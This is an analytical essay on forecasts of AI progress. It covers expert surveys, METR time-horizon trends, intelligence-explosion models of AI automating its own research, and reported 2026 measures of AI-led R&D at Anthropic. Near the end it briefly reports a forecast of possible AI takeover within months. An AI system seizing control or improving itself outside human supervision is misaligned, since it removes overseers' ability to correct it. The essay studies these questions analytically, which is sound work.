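The wording of the question makes a bigger difference to the forecasts than any of these shifts. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but respondents in the latest survey expected machines to reach the occupations milestone 56 years after the tasks milestone. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran it don't know why the gap is so large. Grace and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people may become more cautious after thinking about particular jobs. Respondents had to say when AI would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers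 before they answered the question about all occupations.

The form of the question also had a large effect on the forecasts. Half the respondents in 2023 gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their answers put it 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied a 50 percent chance in 34 years. Grace and colleagues average the two methods because nobody knows which is more accurate. The 17-year gap between the methods is larger than the shift in the combined forecast from 2022 to 2023, but it can't explain that shift, because even the later 2023 answer was earlier than the combined forecast of 2022.

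The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. The response rate fell from 21 percent in 2016 to 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. In 2016, respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents. The latest survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because it recruited from conferences and a journal where those companies now publish less. These researchers know the most about unpublished progress, but they may also be more inclined to believe in it.

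Researchers' forecasts for individual AI tasks haven't been impressive. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gives them a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. Some of the tasks were hard to judge, and rejudging two of them moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The post cautions that accuracy on near-term tasks may be weak evidence of accuracy on distant ones.

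### Forecasters and the benchmarks that overtook them

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. It also surveys superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

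The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote 2050 without mentioning that condition. If we treat the experts' median answers as one person's forecast, the overall chance doesn't reach 50 percent until about 2057.

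This date is 15 years later than AI Impacts' 2042, although the target is in most ways easier. The system has to outperform very good professionals, but only on 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, and it may cost up to five times as much as they do. The two forecasts come from different experts answering different questions. The gap between them is slightly larger than the 13 years by which AI Impacts' date moved between 2022 and 2023.

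A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* thanks the institute for revising its first report after an error involving a question about what the panel would later agree on.

Panellists also predicted METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while the public's forecast was 3 hours. On 8 May 2026, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, already above the public's forecast and close to the experts'.

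To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the 80 percent horizon would have to double about every seven months. That is close to METR's long-run trend since 2019, but horizons at the usual 50 percent success rate had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. At that faster pace, the 80 percent horizon would reach almost 6 hours by the end of the year. The experts may have expected a slowdown or had the older trend in mind.

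The experts and superforecasters predicted even slower progress over the longer term. The median expert expected AI to first reach an 8-hour time horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027.

Experts' underestimation of AI progress is even clearer on programming benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted a top score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of these problems. The institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress, and notes that its earlier work found the same bias.

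Underestimates like these can make steady progress feel like acceleration. Someone who expects a doubling every seven months but keeps seeing one every four will be surprised by nearly every new model, even if the pace never changes.

Benchmark scores may rise faster than the ability to do a whole job, so the forecasts for general intelligence aren't necessarily too late by a similar amount. But the panel has also raised its expectations of AI's wider effects. Its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their rating by no more than one point.

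## What growth rates imply for forecasts

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI system will be able to do a task that takes a skilled person a working month (about 167 hours). To get a date from a growth rate, the forecaster also needs to know how much growth the task requires.

### Extending the number of papers

At 13 percent growth a year, the number of AI papers doubles every 5.7 years. This rate can help predict how many papers there will be in 2032, but not when an AI system will manage a month's work, because nobody knows how many papers that takes.

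The forecaster could try to estimate from past data how the number of papers relates to the time horizon. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 and reached at least 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours takes 3.4 more doublings. The AI Index's count of papers doubles every 8.2 years, so the horizon has doubled about 14 times for each doubling of papers. At that ratio, the field needs 18 percent more papers to reach 167 hours, which it will have in 24 months. Elsevier's newer count doubles every 3.2 years, so by that count the field needs 53 percent more papers, which it will also have in 24 months.

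The two dates match because the growth rate of papers cancels out. The forecaster multiplies by that rate to find how many papers are needed, then divides by it to find the date. Multiplying 3.4 by seven months gives the same answer without counting papers.

The number of papers affects this forecast only when its growth rate changes, and then it can make the forecast less accurate. Submissions to arXiv grew by 9.6 percent a year until 2024 and by 51.5 percent in the year to September 2026. If growth in the time horizon had sped up in proportion, the horizon would now be doubling about every month and a half. But the record score on Epoch AI's index kept rising by about 16 points a year, close to its earlier pace.

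### Extending a capability trend

Forecasters who extrapolate the time-horizon trend don't need to convert the result into another measure, because their question is already about task length. They only have to choose a starting point and a doubling time.

| Starting point | Doublings to reach 167 hours | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, METR's minimum for Claude Mythos Preview | 3.4 | 24 months | 14 months |
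| 24 hours, if its true horizon was half as long again | 2.8 | 20 months | 11 months |
| 3.1 hours, its horizon at 80 percent success | 5.8 | 40 months | 23 months |

If we count from May 2026, the first row gives a date between July 2027 and May 2028. But a system at that point would still fail half of its month-long tasks. For a success rate of four in five, the last row gives a date between spring 2028 and autumn 2029.

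Whether progress is still speeding up matters less over so short a period. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 167 hours after 12 months, compared with 14 months if every doubling takes four months. The difference is much larger over ten doublings, which would take 26 months instead of 40.

Trends in time horizons are also easier to extrapolate than trends in percentage scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems rerun a published paper's analysis to reproduce its results. Their success rate rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to about as high as the test can measure fifteen months later. Extrapolating that trend would soon give a score above 100 percent.

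A trend can still break, and the lack of flattening so far is fairly weak evidence that it won't. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely for that reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling were 160 hours, a horizon of 16 hours would still be growing at 90 percent of its original rate. A four-month doubling time would have lengthened to about 4.4 months, a change too small to detect in METR's data, yet the horizon would never reach 167 hours.

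The most obvious cause of a slowdown would be slower growth in computing power. Developers need chips, electricity and money to keep increasing it, and most of the money comes from investors, whose expectations can change. Local opposition has also become a constraint. It stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and eight other economists.

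Developers could also slow down on purpose. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace but disagreed about how to achieve it.

### Counting AI systems as researchers

The trend could also become steeper if AI systems take over the research behind it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year, while the research effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year from increases in computing power and improvements in algorithms combined.

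They describe the second as growing about 500 times as fast as the first. Ratios of yearly percentages exaggerate the gap when one rate is very high, as the first section's example of Chinese incomes suggests. The doubling times are 17.7 years and 2.6 months, a ratio of about 82, which is still an enormous difference.

If human research grows 4 percent a year and AI research grows 25-fold, then 100 units of human research and 1 unit of AI research this year become 104 and 25 next year, and 108 and 625 the year after. Total effort grows by 28 percent in the first year and more than fivefold in the second. A forecaster who assumed that total effort would keep growing at the first year's rate would greatly underestimate the second year's growth.

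MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth of technological progress could happen in a decade, even if computing power soon stops growing and AI systems don't improve their own software. Their conclusion depends on AI first meaningfully substituting for human researchers, because even a 25-fold increase in effort adds nothing if the system doesn't contribute to research.

One objection is that the comparison adjusts for better tools only on the AI side. It measures AI systems by what their growing computing power and better algorithms let them do, but it measures people only by their number, even though they also get faster computers and better software every year.

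The objection is right, but accounting for it closes only part of the gap between the growth of human and AI research effort. If human researchers' computing power also grew 4.1-fold every year, and had the weight of 0.2 that Douglas and Verstyuk gave it, human effort would grow by about 37 percent a year instead of 4 percent. AI effort would still grow about ten times as fast. Most scientists outside AI gain much less computing power than that.

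A more serious problem is that research may not speed up in proportion to effort. If doubling the effort makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, as the 2016 survey of AI researchers suggested, then 25 times the effort makes progress 5 times as fast.

### Why r above 1 could make progress speed up by itself

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't depend on AI systems improving themselves. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what happens if they do, assuming that AI systems can do all AI software research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed.

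Their simplest example measures progress in "papers". One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The next doubling takes more papers because the easy discoveries are gone, and whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many more it takes.

| Doubling | AI researchers | If each doubling takes 3 times as many papers | If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers |
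|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

In the first case progress slows down, and in the second it speeds up without any added people or chips. Here, a "paper" means a fixed amount of progress. Real papers contribute different amounts, so nobody can fill in this table from a publication database.

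The previous estimates of r, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, do the same job. To double the software once, cumulative effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to supply it, so the time it takes is:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

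If r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long, which is steady exponential growth. Each doubling is shorter than the last if r is above 1, because the exponent is then negative. The next table is based on the assumption that the first doubling takes one month, at the fast end of Eth and Davidson's rough guess.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
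|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9.9 months | 54 months |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 5.9 months | 14 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

When r is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period. Physical limits would stop this, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches those limits.

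Whether r is above or below 1 matters less in the short run than it seems. Progress slows down if r is 0.9 and keeps accelerating if r is 1.2, but the first five doublings of software efficiency take about six months at 0.9 and four at 1.2. Even with an r of 0.7, software would become about 30 times as efficient within the first year.

Eth and Davidson estimate r at roughly 1 to 4 under recent conditions, and at 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing. The calculations in the section on research effort gave a similar spread, from 0.5 to 9. In addition, most of these estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the feedback in the example depends on how efficiently they can run one. We therefore can't tell from the data whether full automation would lead to a runaway or a slowdown.

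### Limits from computing power and delays

A fixed amount of computing power for experiments could hold research back, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Eth and Davidson concede that past researchers could make the easy discoveries at each new scale as their computing power grew, which wouldn't be possible with fixed hardware.

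Training time also limits how fast AI can progress. If every generation of AI has to train for several months before it can help build the next, progress can't double every few days. But developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective computing power.

There is probably a minimum time between generations, though. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the growth rate would stop rising once developers reached it. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last, and the gap between them falls from six months to three and then to one, where it stays. Capability would then double every month, which is extremely fast but is steady exponential growth again.

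AI may also be good at only some of the research. If half of the computing power for training goes into a process that AI can improve and half into one it can't, eliminating the first half would only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress speeds up and then stalls because of the parts AI can't improve.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that several observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging ones. An experiment by METR fits that view. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models an already heavily improved version and budgets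 of up to $10,000, and they made only small further gains. People also find that stage hard, and METR estimated that each extra percent of speed had taken them about 16 hours, mostly on ideas that failed.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that an AI system needs a supply of real problems to get good at solving them, and that these come only from slow and expensive use outside the laboratory. The argument seems least convincing for mathematics and programming, where developers can generate the problems themselves. It is more plausible for running a company or treating patients.

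### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Until recently, these arguments were mostly about the future. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company used a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90 percent of the work, but does none of it fully autonomously.

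IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were.

An obvious weakness is that the model rates its own contribution. Also, if many categories were just below the "leads" threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large share of the work above it.

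Even at face value, 26 percent doesn't imply a large speed-up. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Claude presumably speeds up the rest as well. But people still have to review its code, and The Decoder reports that this is the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Spending, like the number of researchers, measures effort, and it can quadruple in two months without a matching change in progress.

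The results have changed more slowly. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress. METR's October assessment then found the 1.9-fold speed-up on the company's own index. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, quotes METR as ruling out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause, and guessing that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If that guess is right, AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders can't check this without the redacted data.

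According to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Anthropic acknowledged in November that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. Woodhouse concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. That goes too far if Anthropic still uses the term as it did in September, for a model that builds its successor fully autonomously. A doubled pace under human supervision would not meet that definition, though it may matter just as much for a forecast.

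METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating any of it. The review also warned that staff surveys about productivity are hard to calibrate, a problem that would apply to the later 12-fold estimate from Anthropic's employees.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

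Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether AI's help with research is already enough to keep progress accelerating if the number of researchers and the computing power for training stop growing. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is above 1:

- The first is r. They set it to 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year.
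- The second is how much research effort rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The third is how many points models gain from better software. They estimate 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold rise in efficiency.

With these values, a one-point gain has to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. To test this, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI's help was close to zero at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers later estimated that it made them four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, which is less than the required 15 percent.

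The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the productivity gain. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. For the 12-fold estimate, the table uses a gap of 21 points, roughly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.

| Gain in productivity | Index points | Gain per point | Strength of the feedback (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 16 | 2% | 0.14 |
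| 2-fold | 16 | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 16 | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 21 | 13% | 0.77 |

All four estimates are below 1, and they are probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and their work is only one input to research. But feedback below 1 still speeds up progress. At a strength of 0.56, an initial 1 percent improvement in software eventually leads to another 0.56 percent, which leads to another 0.31 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent.

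The conclusion depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year. If effort still only tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15 to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. Faster growth in effort would lower r, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

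In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He calculated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the formula above, this means a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, or a productivity gain of about 1.3- to 1.6-fold. Much of his disagreement with the economists could therefore depend on how far one believes engineers' estimates of their own productivity.

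Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. That was a reasonable reading of the record scores on Epoch AI's index, which had risen steadily since late 2024, but METR's October findings make it harder to defend in Anthropic's case. According to Noahpinion, the economists Garicano and Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. If so, the acceleration depends on budgets that keep growing.

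The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics. He writes that models went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He expects the same mixture of persistence and skill to work on AI research. The comparison works well for problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, but less well for new ways of training large models, which can take weeks and a large share of a company's chips to test.

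### How forecasts changed after October

METR's October assessment led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi discusses a new update from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Unlike the group, he puts the chance of a superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, which implies that the group puts it at 50 percent or more. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

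These forecasters were responding to the same report about one company, so their forecasts don't independently confirm one another. Thezvi thinks many of them were correcting an earlier mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace, and anyone who believed the companies would have changed their forecasts months earlier. He also warns that small differences in the assumed acceleration can produce very different dates.

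Forecasters had expected much less a year earlier. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster an 8 percent chance, that the growth rate of effective computing power (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. A 1.9-fold increase is smaller than a tripling and covers only one company, so those forecasts could still be right.

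### From capability to economic effect

Faster progress in AI research needn't change the economy equally fast. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI requires only narrow capabilities, so AI systems could quickly get better at speeding up training code while improving much more slowly at most other work.

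Broad capabilities can also take a long time to have an effect. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. If AI cuts the design to a week, patients wait about eight years instead of ten. The wait then stays the same, however much AI improves, until someone finds a faster way to run the trials.

In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. By comparison, time horizons would grow more than 300-fold in three years at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

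The executives expected AI to have a little larger effect over the next three years. On average, they thought it would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent. If productivity means output per worker, this implies about 0.6 percent fewer jobs.

The forecasters could be too cautious, as AI experts have been about benchmarks, and firms that start late may adopt AI quickly once they do. Economic output also excludes some of AI's benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which people wanted far more money to give up chatbots than AI companies earn from them.

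A slow economic effect could slow AI progress. Companies buy computing power largely with investors' money, and investors expect revenue. If customers gain only 1.4 percent in three years, companies may find it harder to pay for the chips that the capability forecasts assume.
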